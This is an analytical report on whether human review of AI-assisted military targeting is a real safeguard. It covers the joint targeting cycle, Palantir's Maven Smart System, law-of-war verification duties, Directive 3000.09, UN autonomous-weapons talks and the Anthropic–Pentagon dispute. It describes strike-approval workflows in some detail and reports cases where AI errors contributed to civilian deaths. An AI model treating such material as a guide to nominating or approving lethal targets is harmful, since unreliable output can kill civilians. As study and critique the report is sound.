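# Human Review of AI-Assisted Military Targeting: Safeguard or Formality?

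## How a target is chosen, and where AI and human reviewers come in

Targeting is how armed forces choose what to attack, rank possible targets and decide how to attack them. Intelligence analysts, staff officers and military lawyers do this work, and in the past decade several armed forces have handed parts of it to artificial intelligence. Software now finds vehicles and buildings in aerial imagery, rates people as likely members of armed groups and summarises the documents that officers read. In September 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that one AI platform, the Maven Smart System, had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of war with Iran (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). That is an average of about 340 targets a day.

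Commanders answer worries about mistakes by pointing to the human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve each action first. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes a post by Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command: "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." Critics reply that this assurance draws attention away from how often the software is wrong. At a Washington hearing in September 2026, some warned that AI targeting may outpace the people who have to check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Defenders of human review hold that people still stop errors, apply the law and bear responsibility.

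The software at issue is a decision-support system, which informs or recommends but leaves the decision to a person. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, distinguishes the direct harm caused when an autonomous weapon misidentifies something from the harm caused by a decision-support system's mistake, which occurs only through what people then do with it. Scholars have focused mostly on autonomous weapons, as Dorsey and Bo (2025) point out in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, written for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) compare the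 two technologies phase by phase because both change what people do in a decision to use force.

### One planned target, from objective to assessment

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides the US procedure, called the joint targeting cycle, into six phases. Staff may work on several phases at once. The Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026), for new targeting staff, still covers the same six.

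Suppose US planners are considering a fuel depot on the edge of a town as a possible target. The depot supplies a military airfield and may also supply the town's petrol stations.

In phase 1, before any specific target is chosen, the joint force commander, who directs the land, sea and air units in an operation, issues objectives and guidance. The guidance covers which kinds of target matter most, what counts as an adequate identification, and which approvals the commander delegates to subordinates. If one objective is to keep enemy aircraft on the ground, a fuel depot becomes a possible target. AI has a modest role at this stage. Large language models, the generative AI behind chatbots, can help planners develop possible courses of action, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer by Matt Mande and Gregory Allen published by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

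In phase 2, target development, analysts study the enemy's air defence as a system and work down from airfields to runways, munitions and fuel. They ask how much the depot contributes, how soon its loss would ground aircraft given the reserves elsewhere, and how quickly the enemy could repair it. Once they single it out, the depot becomes a nomination, which is a person, place or object that someone has put forward as a possible target. Staff open an electronic folder for it and add intelligence, imagery, aimpoints and legal information in stages.

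Most targeting AI is used in this phase. Computer vision software detects and labels objects in images or video, and can find and count tanker lorries in satellite pictures. Data-fusion software puts drone video, radar and intercepted signals on one map. Language models scan and summarise documents, as Anthropic's Claude did inside US targeting software, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Scoring systems rank people. Israel's Lavender, for example, marked potential targets by their apparent links to Hamas, according to *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), an investigation by Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties.

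The next step for the depot is vetting, which checks whether the intelligence behind the nomination is accurate, including whether the site really is a fuel depot and who draws fuel from it. Vetting is optional under Joint Chiefs of Staff doctrine. The commander asks the intelligence agencies to vet a target that carries a high risk of mischaracterisation or that may have civilian as well as military uses, as the depot may. The Joint Chiefs advise against vetting every target because that would strain the agencies and leave too little capacity for the risky cases. The agencies' answer does not bind the commander, who may still attack a target they have doubts about. This approach predates the current generation of AI. If software multiplies the nominations and the agencies do not grow in step, they can vet only a smaller share of them.

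In validation, a board or similar body checks whether striking the depot would be lawful and would serve the commander's aims. It compares the nomination with the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders governing when forces may open fire. If the depot passes, it goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if some kinds of attack on it are off limits. Commands also keep a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals, schools, embassies and religious sites. *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) describes the 230-page instruction that governs this phase. In the instruction, the Joint Chiefs acknowledge that careless target development can do strategic damage to the United States and its allies.

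In 2018 the target lists, the no-strike lists and the text in the target folders were all in one national database, replicated across hundreds of sites, so everyone worked from the same entries. The drawback is what this reference calls shared error, a mistake the reviewer cannot see because it comes from data the machine also used. If the database wrongly lists the depot as purely military, software that draws on it will describe the depot that way, and an officer who checks the description against the database will find that they match.

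Next, specialists match weapons to the target (phase 3). They work out which part of the depot to hit, with which weapons and how many, and then estimate the harm to civilians and civilian property. Trained, certified staff normally produce this collateral damage estimate. Computer programs were already doing much of the weapon-matching arithmetic in 2018. The Joint Chiefs say that a decision to strike where civilians may die cannot rest on a numerical process or a casualty estimate alone. If the expected damage exceeds a threshold for the region, the case goes to the secretary of defense or the president.

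Phase 4 is the commander's decision on a list of targets, the approval that people usually have in mind when they speak of a human in the loop. Staff condense each target's folder into a short brief, add the weapon options and the collateral damage estimate, and present a recommended plan. The commander approves, rejects or amends the draft list. A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, reviews the choice of targets and the assignment of forces, and lawyers should be on hand at every level of command throughout the cycle. Among other things, they advise on whether the attacker has taken feasible precautions, the practicable steps that the law of war requires to spare civilians. AI can also be used in this phase to rank the aircraft or missiles available for each target, and a language model could draft the brief.

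Years can pass between listing a target and attacking it, so phase 5, mission planning and execution, includes another check. Staff should confirm that the depot still matters to the objective and that its location is right. If it becomes apparent that the target is no longer lawful, they must cancel or suspend the attack. Former US military leaders told Albergotti that human reviewers go over a planned target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, common practice is to send the target on to computer vision software, which compares satellite images for changes. The software therefore checks the target after a person does, and only if that person notices something odd.

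After the strike, analysts assess the damage to the depot, the performance of the weapons and the harm to civilians, and recommend whether to attack again (phase 6). Their reports can update the databases automatically, so mistaken findings as well as correct ones can be used in the next round of targeting.

### When the target appears during operations

Deliberate targeting produces planned targets, such as a depot that stays in place. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that come up during current operations, usually within the running 24-hour period, such as a missile launcher that drives out of a tunnel and may be gone in twenty minutes. For these targets, the doctrine has a shorter sequence of six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Sensors detect something (find), confirm its identity and position (fix) and keep it in view (track). The fourth step, "target", includes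 validation, the check against the no-strike list, the collateral damage estimate and the decision to attack. The crew or battery then attacks (engage), and someone makes a first estimate of the result (assess).

The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general standard of diligence in both kinds of targeting, but concede that staff may know a dynamic target in less detail when they strike it. The time available varies a good deal, and an aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons may carry out the whole sequence by itself, with much less coordination and a much shorter approval process. The commander can also designate time-sensitive targets in advance, such as a particular enemy leader or a ship carrying weapons of mass destruction, accepting a higher risk in exchange for an immediate response. For these targets, people make much of the judgement before anyone has seen the actual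 target, when they write the guidance on what qualifies and how much risk to civilians is tolerable.

According to Albergotti, the military's AI is built mostly to identify unknown or moving targets, and less for fixed sites already on a list. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts an early case, drawing on the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. During the 2019 raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, computer vision detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander ordered an attack on it. Two men died, and a third, a farm labourer named Barakat, lost an arm. He says they were on their way home from work. The US military rejected his claim.

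### The Maven Smart System

"Maven" can mean either Project Maven or the Maven Smart System. Project Maven is a Pentagon programme, founded in 2017, that develops AI for the armed forces, including computer vision models. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested. The data-analytics company Palantir builds the Maven Smart System, the platform on which users see the output of those models alongside many other feeds. The system had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September, a Pentagon official told the conference that Harper covered. The deputy defense secretary has ordered the military to make the system a permanent budgeted programme.

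The user looks at a map. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown considerably. When a computer vision model finds a possible target in live drone or satellite video, a yellow box appears around it, and an analyst can confirm or correct the label. In the same program, the user can then select the target, compare the weapons within reach (by time to strike, distance and fuel), order the strike and watch the result. Stanley has said that this used to take eight or nine systems, and that people moved detections between them by hand. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* summarises a talk in which Stanley said that the platform also generated courses of action for strike units in the Iran war, including the direction of attack and the munitions.

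Language models came later and let users ask the system questions in ordinary English, analyse uploaded documents and look for patterns across thousands of computer vision detections. Claude filled this role at the start of the Iran war. By then the Pentagon had fallen out with Anthropic over the company's limits on surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump had given federal agencies six months to stop using the model. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to supply their own models for classified networks.

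The best-known measure of what Maven achieves comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which a targeting cell of about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a cell that had more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This compares an exercise with a war, and it measures output, not how many of the targets were right. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reported in 2024 an ambition to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, which calls for the same caution. CSIS maintains that the platform speeds up targeting without any loss of rigour, but its figures cover only speed and staffing. The claim still has some merit. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, recalled that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time assembling data and 3 percent analysing it. Software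 that assembles the data could leave them far more time to examine each target, but commanders could equally choose to have them examine many more targets, with no more time for each.

Maven remains a decision-support system as long as a person approves the target, though that person's role can become very small. Rozouvan spoke with Palantir representatives in May 2026 and reported in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that users can automate elements of the underlying platform to the point where a human approves the target and the software connects the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier approved the target with one tap on a phone or tablet. Without that step, the arrangement would be hard to distinguish from an autonomous weapon.

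### Which human, and what did they approve?

Before a bomb falls on the depot, half a dozen people or groups may have approved some part of the strike, and "a human approved it" could refer to any of them.

| Who | What they approve | What they normally take as given |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst reviewing a computer vision label | That the object is a tanker lorry | Nothing about its owner or purpose follows from the label |
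| Intelligence agencies, if the commander asks for vetting | That the site does what the folder describes | The commander's reasons for wanting it hit |
| Validation board | That an attack fits the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's guidance | The facts in the folder |
| Collateral damage specialist | The expected civilian harm from a given weapon | That the target is a fuel depot |
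| Staff judge advocate | That the choice of targets and forces is lawful | The facts in the folder and the damage estimate |
| Commander | The list, its order and the risk | The staff work behind each brief |
| Aircrew or weapon operator | That this is the right place and nothing visible has changed | The reasons the target is on the list |

Only the analyst and the agencies focus mainly on whether the intelligence is accurate, and the agencies' check is optional. If they miss an error, several later reviewers can approve the target even though each is doing their own job properly. The lawyer, for instance, may give sound advice based on intelligence that wrongly identifies a civilian fuel depot as military.

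How much protection the checks give depends on the software's precision, the share of its nominations that are correct, and on the reviewer's catch rate, the share of wrong nominations that the reviewer rejects. Precision differs from overall accuracy, which also counts everything the software correctly ignored. Reviewers can fail through automation bias, relying on a machine's output more than its reliability warrants, or through algorithm aversion, rejecting output they should have followed. Jack Shanahan, a former director of Project Maven, told Albergotti that he expects a risk of automation bias, with over-reliance on machines "short-circuiting critical human review".

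Outsiders can seldom measure any of this, and the military may not be able to measure it from its own records either. In February 2024, US aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer said publicly that machine learning had helped identify targets. One of the strikes killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. When Airwars and *The Independent* asked whether AI had played a part in his death, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that it had, and later said the military had "no way of knowing" whether AI had assisted the strike that killed him.

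## What law and doctrine require of the person who approves a strike

People who approve strikes are governed by the law of war, by their own armed forces' rules and, much more loosely, by governments' promises to one another about AI. When software has nominated the target, the most important questions are whether these texts cap the share of targets that may be wrong and whether they specify what the approver has to examine.

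### Distinction, doubt and verification

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Its basic rule, called distinction, is that attackers may direct force at fighters and military objectives but not at civilians or civilian objects. Under Article 50, anyone who does not belong to the armed forces, or to certain groups that fight alongside them, is a civilian, and an attacker must treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting.

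Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The fuel depot on the edge of town would qualify if it supplies the airfield and its loss would ground aircraft. It would probably not qualify if the air force had switched to another depot a year ago, even if the analyst's file was accurate when it was written. If an attacker is unsure whether a place of worship, home, school or other object that normally serves civilians is contributing to military action, the attacker must presume that it is not.

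Neither article specifies how much doubt triggers the presumption. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption about persons applies only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the available information. A confidence score from software does not settle the matter. If a model gives the depot a score of 85 percent, the treaty does not specify whether the remaining 15 percent is too much doubt, and the score may measure only how closely the shapes in a satellite picture resemble fuel tanks, not who uses the fuel.

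Article 57 turns these principles into duties for the people who plan or decide upon an attack. The most relevant duty, quoted in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026), is to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is neither a civilian nor a civilian object. They must also choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm as far as feasible, and warn civilians in advance where circumstances permit. Under the rule of proportionality, they may not launch an attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.

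Proportionality gives little protection against mistaken identity. An approver who wrongly believes that a civilian depot fuels fighter jets will weigh the expected deaths against a large military advantage, when the true advantage is nil. The approval can be wrong even if the casualty estimate is accurate. Verification is therefore the duty that matters for the errors that targeting software makes.

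That duty extends only to what is feasible, a limit that Queguiner discusses in the *International Review of the Red Cross*. States commonly take "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances, given both military and humanitarian considerations. In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), Human Rights Watch accepts that feasibility depends on context but argues that an armed force cannot use time pressure it created as an excuse. On this view, commanders who choose an AI-enabled method that leaves two minutes to verify each target cannot defend a poor check by saying they had only two minutes. This is a campaign group's reading of the treaty, not settled law. Woodcock and Dorsey worry that practice will instead weaken the standard. Lawyers judge a commander's decision by what a reasonable commander would have done, so if all commanders work at high speed,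 a two-minute check may come to look reasonable.

In 2000, a committee that had reviewed NATO's 1999 air campaign for the prosecutor of the UN's Yugoslavia tribunal gave one of the fuller official accounts of the duty to verify targets. During the campaign, NATO aircraft had bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which US planners had mistaken for a Yugoslav military supply agency. The committee concluded that the duty to verify is high but not absolute. Commanders must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating intelligence, and their forces must use the available technical means to identify targets, but they have discretion over which resources to use and how. The committee added that a small number of failures does not necessarily make precautions inadequate if they work in a "very high" percentage of cases, but it did not specify a figure.

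The committee assigned no responsibility to the aircrew, who had received the wrong target. It also thought it inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible, because another agency had misinformed them. By that reasoning, an approver who relies in good faith on a bad database entry may bear no criminal responsibility, even though the check has failed completely. However, Woodcock and Dorsey argue that an attack may be unlawful if the commander knew, or should have known, that the target might be a civilian object.

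Lawyers also disagree about whether Article 57 requires a human to do the verifying. Some read it as requiring an analysis, which a machine might one day do as well as an officer. Human Rights Watch argues that the law presupposes a decision-maker with the training, information, time and procedures needed to exercise real judgement. Under the first reading, an approver who adds nothing breaks no rule if the analysis behind the nomination is sound, whereas under the second the approver's working conditions are also a legal matter.

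### States that have not ratified the Protocol

The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified Additional Protocol I, but they are still bound by customary law, the rules that states follow out of a sense of legal obligation. The ICRC notes in its online casebook that the rules on the conduct of hostilities appear in both the Protocol and customary law, and that the customary versions apply to civil wars as well as wars between states. Diakonia's *IHL principle of precautions in attack*, a guide from a Swedish aid organisation, places the central duty of precaution in Rule 15 of the ICRC's study of customary law. Rule 14 covers proportionality, and Rule 16 repeats the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target.

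The United States accepts distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions as binding, but earlier editions of the Pentagon's Law of War Manual denied that customary international law contained a presumption of civilian status. The department reversed this position in July 2023. Commanders must now presume that a person or object is protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates a military objective. The effect of this rule on AI-assisted targeting depends largely on whether the software's output counts as such information. If it does, the software's nomination of a target can remove the doubt that should have led the approver to check more carefully.

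### Directive 3000.09 and the software it leaves out

The best-known American rule on human judgement is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. Its central policy requires designers to make sure that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

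The department does not define "appropriate". CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, notes that the phrase did not change from 2012 and has been central to the US position at the United Nations. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for missing a chance to clarify it, and the Arms Control Association also noted the lack of an explanation. The policy is also a design rule, so a weapon complies if it allows the operator to exercise judgement. A separate and equally open-ended duty covers whether the operator does so in a given case. It requires the operator to act with "appropriate care" and in line with the law of war and the rules of engagement.

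Developers must test hardware and software in realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt, until there is "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will function as anticipated. The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area that the commander intended, or break off or ask the operator for more input. Testers must look for unanticipated behaviour, confirm that engineers can reprogram the algorithms quickly, and test again when the software changes. The services must certify that operators have had training. The interface must distinguish the operator's actions from the machine's, give feedback on the system's status, and provide procedures for switching functions on and off. These requirements help an operator understand the weapon, but they do not oblige anyone to show the operator the evidence about a particular target.

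The directive sets no maximum error rate either. It assigns the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" but lists none. According to the glossary, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives.

An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. Suppose a commander orders a strike on the depot because a file wrongly lists it as military, and the missile hits the depot. Because the commander intended to hit it, the definition, read literally, does not cover this error, even though bad databases cause errors of this kind.

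Most decision-support software falls outside the directive because the department excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". The Maven Smart System recommends targets and relays orders, but it carries no munitions. The boundary is less clear where the software connects directly to a weapon. If engineers put target-finding software into an armed drone, the drone can count as a semi-autonomous weapon. That category includes weapons that alert an operator to potential targets, as long as the operator keeps control over which ones to engage.

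The directive's design and testing rules apply to semi-autonomous weapons, but the senior review does not, because an operator selects the targets. That review requires three top officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three to approve them again before fielding, unless the deputy secretary of defense grants a waiver for urgent military need. The directive does not specify how much thought the operator must give to selecting a target.

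Before forces can field an autonomous weapon that needs senior review, the directive requires officials to verify that someone is monitoring changes in its data inputs that could contribute to failures. It imposes no such duty on the managers of a separate program that passes old records to a human approver, which is odd because outdated data in either system could lead to an attack on the same wrong building.

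Other rules do cover decision-support software. The law of war governs any attack that results from it, and the department's 2020 ethical principles for AI call for appropriate judgement, well-defined uses and testing throughout a system's life. Like the directive, the principles contain no numbers. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the House Armed Services Committee has proposed extending the directive to targeting and planning software. The article quotes Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, as saying this would be a "big change". The directive also binds only the Defense Department. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, points out that it does not apply to the CIA, which has played an active role in drone strikes abroad.

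US targeting doctrine comes closer to describing what a reviewer does, but it lets the commander decide whether to request vetting. Staff can therefore validate a target and follow the doctrine without asking the intelligence agencies whether the underlying facts are right. Article 57 is stricter in principle because it makes verifying the target a legal duty. But it does not specify a method, so a commander who skipped formal vetting could argue that staff had verified the depot in some other way.

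At least one internal rule sets a time limit. Woodcock and Dorsey cite a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who said in a documentary that analysts must revalidate developed targets every three to five years and that the updates fell well behind. Even if analysts met this schedule, an approver could rely on a record that is several years old, although a building can change hands or purpose in a week during a war.

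### What governments have said to one another

Campaigners and the Red Cross want states to guarantee "meaningful human control" over the use of force. The phrase entered the debate on autonomous weapons in about 2013 and still has no agreed legal definition. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, argues that nobody can be meaningfully accountable without such control. Human Rights Watch extends the idea to decision-support software. It says that the speed and scale of operations must stay within what users can mentally handle, that decisions to use force must be deliberate and informed, and that life-and-death decisions must not become automatic in practice. These requirements describe a reviewer's working conditions better than anything in Directive 3000.09, but they do not list the evidence to check or set a limit on error.

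The US government has preferred the word "judgment". In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, it argued that an operator could control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise little or no judgment, by reflexively pressing a button to approve whatever the system recommended. So the US government and its critics agree, at least in their stated positions, that reflexive approval is not enough.

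Those talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. A Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) spent three years on the elements of a possible agreement. The group's draft *Rolling text* (December 2025) covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks.

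The draft's central phrase on the role of people was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Delegates debated its meaning in September 2025, according to *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks. The group's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* reports that a few participants later pressed for stronger wording, stating that human judgement and control must always remain.

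The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026, the group's chair said (United Nations transcript, 2026). Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new legal obligations, according to another United Nations transcript.

A review conference in Geneva then had to decide whether to open treaty negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed doing so, and Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented negotiations from opening. The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers the technology.

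On 21 November the conference instead gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument, and put off the choice between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half full or half empty.

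A binding treaty might still have done little for the person who reviews AI-generated targets. A weapon that waits for a person to approve each target does not act without human intervention, so it would fall outside a definition like the one in the 2025 draft. Unless negotiators specify what counts as intervention, a single tap on a screen could keep a system outside the treaty. States discussed decision-support software separately, in informal UN exchanges on military AI in June 2026. Human Rights Watch used the occasion to call for a moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions.

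Decision-support software does fall under the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of non-binding commitments that the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed. These states say they will test military AI rigorously within well-defined uses, have senior officials oversee its high-consequence applications, and train the people who use it to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. The training commitment is unusual because it addresses the possibility that the human check itself will fail. Human Rights Watch objects that such declarations are framed in terms of "responsibility", which is vaguer than the obligations states already have under the law of war.

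The US and Chinese statements of November 2026 are vaguer still. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke reported in December that, in China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Requiring humans to be involved is weaker than requiring them to approve a strike, because an analyst who corrects the label on a lorry is involved in the strike that follows without deciding anything about it.

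### Flexible standards and the signature problem

| Text | Whom it binds | Maximum share of wrong targets | What the approver must examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I | States that ratified it; others through parallel custom | None | Whatever is feasible to verify the target |
| Directive 3000.09 | The US Defense Department, for weapon systems | None; "acceptable levels" of unintended engagements | No specified evidence about the target |
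| Joint Chiefs of Staff doctrine | US joint forces, as guidance | None | Law, guidance and rules of engagement; vetting is optional |
| Political Declaration | Nobody legally | None | No specified evidence; users need training |
| US and Chinese statements, November 2026 | Nobody legally | None | Nothing specified |

Governments have reasons for leaving these requirements unspecified. A crew defending a ship against incoming missiles has seconds to act and little chance of hitting a civilian, while planners considering a strike on a depot near houses may have weeks. A rule that suited the planners, such as requiring two independent sources and an hour of study, would prevent the crew from responding in time. According to the 2018 US paper, the right level of judgement varies with the weapon, the setting and the machine's function.

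A maximum error rate has problems of its own. Software that is right 98 percent of the time about tanks in a desert may do far worse in a city, so a single figure would be too strict in one place and too lax in the other. Commanders might also treat a permitted 5 percent error rate as an allowance, whereas the law requires them to do everything feasible in each attack. An open standard can also become more demanding without being renegotiated. Once a commander can get a new satellite image of the depot in ten minutes, it is much harder to argue that checking one was not feasible.

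The objection to an open standard is that an approver can appear to meet it simply by signing. If no rule specifies what to examine, the record is the same whether a commander studied a target's file for an hour or approved the strike without reading it. The armed force decides what was appropriate or feasible, usually in secret, and the time available for each target depends on how many targets it has chosen to process. Even the operator in the US government's own example, who reflexively presses a button, would be hard to detect under Directive 3000.09, because compliance depends on whether the operator was able to exercise judgement, not on whether they did.

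For planned targets, the objection seems stronger than the defence. A rule could specify what the approver must look at and still leave flexibility about how much checking is enough. For example, it could require the approver to see when someone last confirmed the depot's use, and from what source, without fixing how recent the confirmation has to be. US forces already use numerical standards in targeting. They sort target coordinates into six categories by expected error, the best of them accurate to within 20 feet, and they send a strike to higher authority when expected civilian harm passes a set threshold. They have no comparable standard for how sure they must be that the target is a military depot.

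## The argument that debate about human review hides inaccurate AI

A contract dispute brought human approval of strikes into wide public debate in February 2026. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had signed a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), talks over the terms broke down because the Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes and Anthropic wanted two exceptions.

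The exceptions were mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, objected to the surveillance on principle, but his objection to autonomous weapons was largely about reliability. He wrote that such weapons may one day prove critical to national defence, but that today's leading models are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He did not object to the military's existing use of Claude for intelligence analysis and operational planning. Anthropic later repeated that operational decisions belong to the military.

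The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the military did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, the German broadcaster DW reported. But according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026), Anthropic said that the Pentagon's new contract language had made "virtually no progress" on either exception. Both sides therefore said publicly that they wanted a person involved, but they disagreed about whether a supplier could hold the department to that.

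The administration then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two legal provisions. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. She wrote that national security is not "a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics" (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

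OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day before the war with Iran began. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) reproduces the main clause, which bars the department from using the models to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This adds little to existing policy, since Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack. OpenAI also relies on technical limits, chiefly that its models run in the cloud and not on the weapon, and on its own security-cleared engineers. It describes these engineers as being "in the loop", but they help run the system and do not approve strikes.

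The same contract requires rigorous testing, but only of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. Neither company said in these statements how often its model is wrong when it summarises intelligence or suggests a target. Much of the commentary focused on who decides. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is whether AI supports or controls the kill chain, the military's term for the steps from finding a target to striking it. Villar (2026), in *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line*, complained that Anthropic's position seemed to treat the mere presence of a person who authorises the strike as the central safeguard.

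### Khlaaf's argument in four steps

Heidy Khlaaf thinks both companies' red lines have distracted people from a more basic problem. She is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, and worked on safety in nuclear defence and aviation before a spell at OpenAI. The following account of her argument combines a written statement and several interviews.

1. Generative AI is often wrong, especially in situations unlike those in its training data, and war produces such situations all the time. Models also fabricate outputs, known as hallucinations. Khlaaf regards this as inherent in systems that work by predicting what is probable.
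2. Reviewers cannot catch most of these errors. People under pressure tend to accept a machine's recommendation without corroborating it, and they often cannot find out why the model made it.
3. Arguing over who approves a strike draws scrutiny away from accuracy, because it encourages the belief that mistakes are tolerable as long as a person is there to correct them.
4. Armed forces should therefore show that a system is accurate and reliable enough for the job before they use it, whatever the level of oversight.

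The last step comes from safety engineering, which, she points out, has long required proof of reliability before use. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) similarly concludes from the law of war that the public should not have to trust companies' assurances, and that states should show, in a way others can verify, that they use these tools lawfully.

The first step of Khlaaf's argument is open to challenge as she states it. She has put the accuracy of generative AI at 50 percent in one place and at 30 to 60 percent in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* (2026), without naming a test for either figure. She also told the programme that AI will fail as soon as it meets an unfamiliar situation in war. That is too sweeping, since current models solve many problems that appear nowhere in their training data. She needs only the narrower claim that they are wrong too often at targeting.

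She has argued the second step in a weaker and a stronger form. In the AI Now Institute's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military*, she doubts that people who double-check AI can catch every mistake. Few would disagree, and a check that misses some errors can still be worth having. The argument depends on a stronger claim, that reviewers miss so many errors that the targets they approve are hardly more reliable than those the machine generated.

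One of her own examples, though, suggests that people can catch the AI's mistakes. She told Democracy Now! about an Associated Press investigation of Israel's use of language models to translate intercepted Arabic. In one case the software took a word for "payment" to mean a payload, which put people on a target list, but someone noticed the mistake. One case is little evidence of how often such mistakes are caught, and reporters seldom hear about the ones nobody notices.

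Khlaaf also uses Amodei's admission against Anthropic. She argues that a model too unreliable for autonomous weapons is also too unreliable for decision support, because often the only difference is a person who is likely to defer to it. This holds only if the reviewer catches almost none of the model's errors, so it depends on her second step. A hospital can sensibly use software to flag possible tumours even if it is too unreliable to order surgery, because a radiologist looks at the scan.

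In the AI Now Institute's *U.S. military is using AI to help plan Iran air attacks*, she makes her most severe charge, that speed is "a cover for indiscriminate targeting" when the models are so inaccurate. Lawyers use "indiscriminate" more narrowly, for attacks that are not, or cannot be, directed at a specific military objective. A commander who bombs the wrong building, honestly believing it is a barracks, has not necessarily made an indiscriminate attack, but that defence would be much weaker if the commander knowingly relied on a tool that was wrong half the time.

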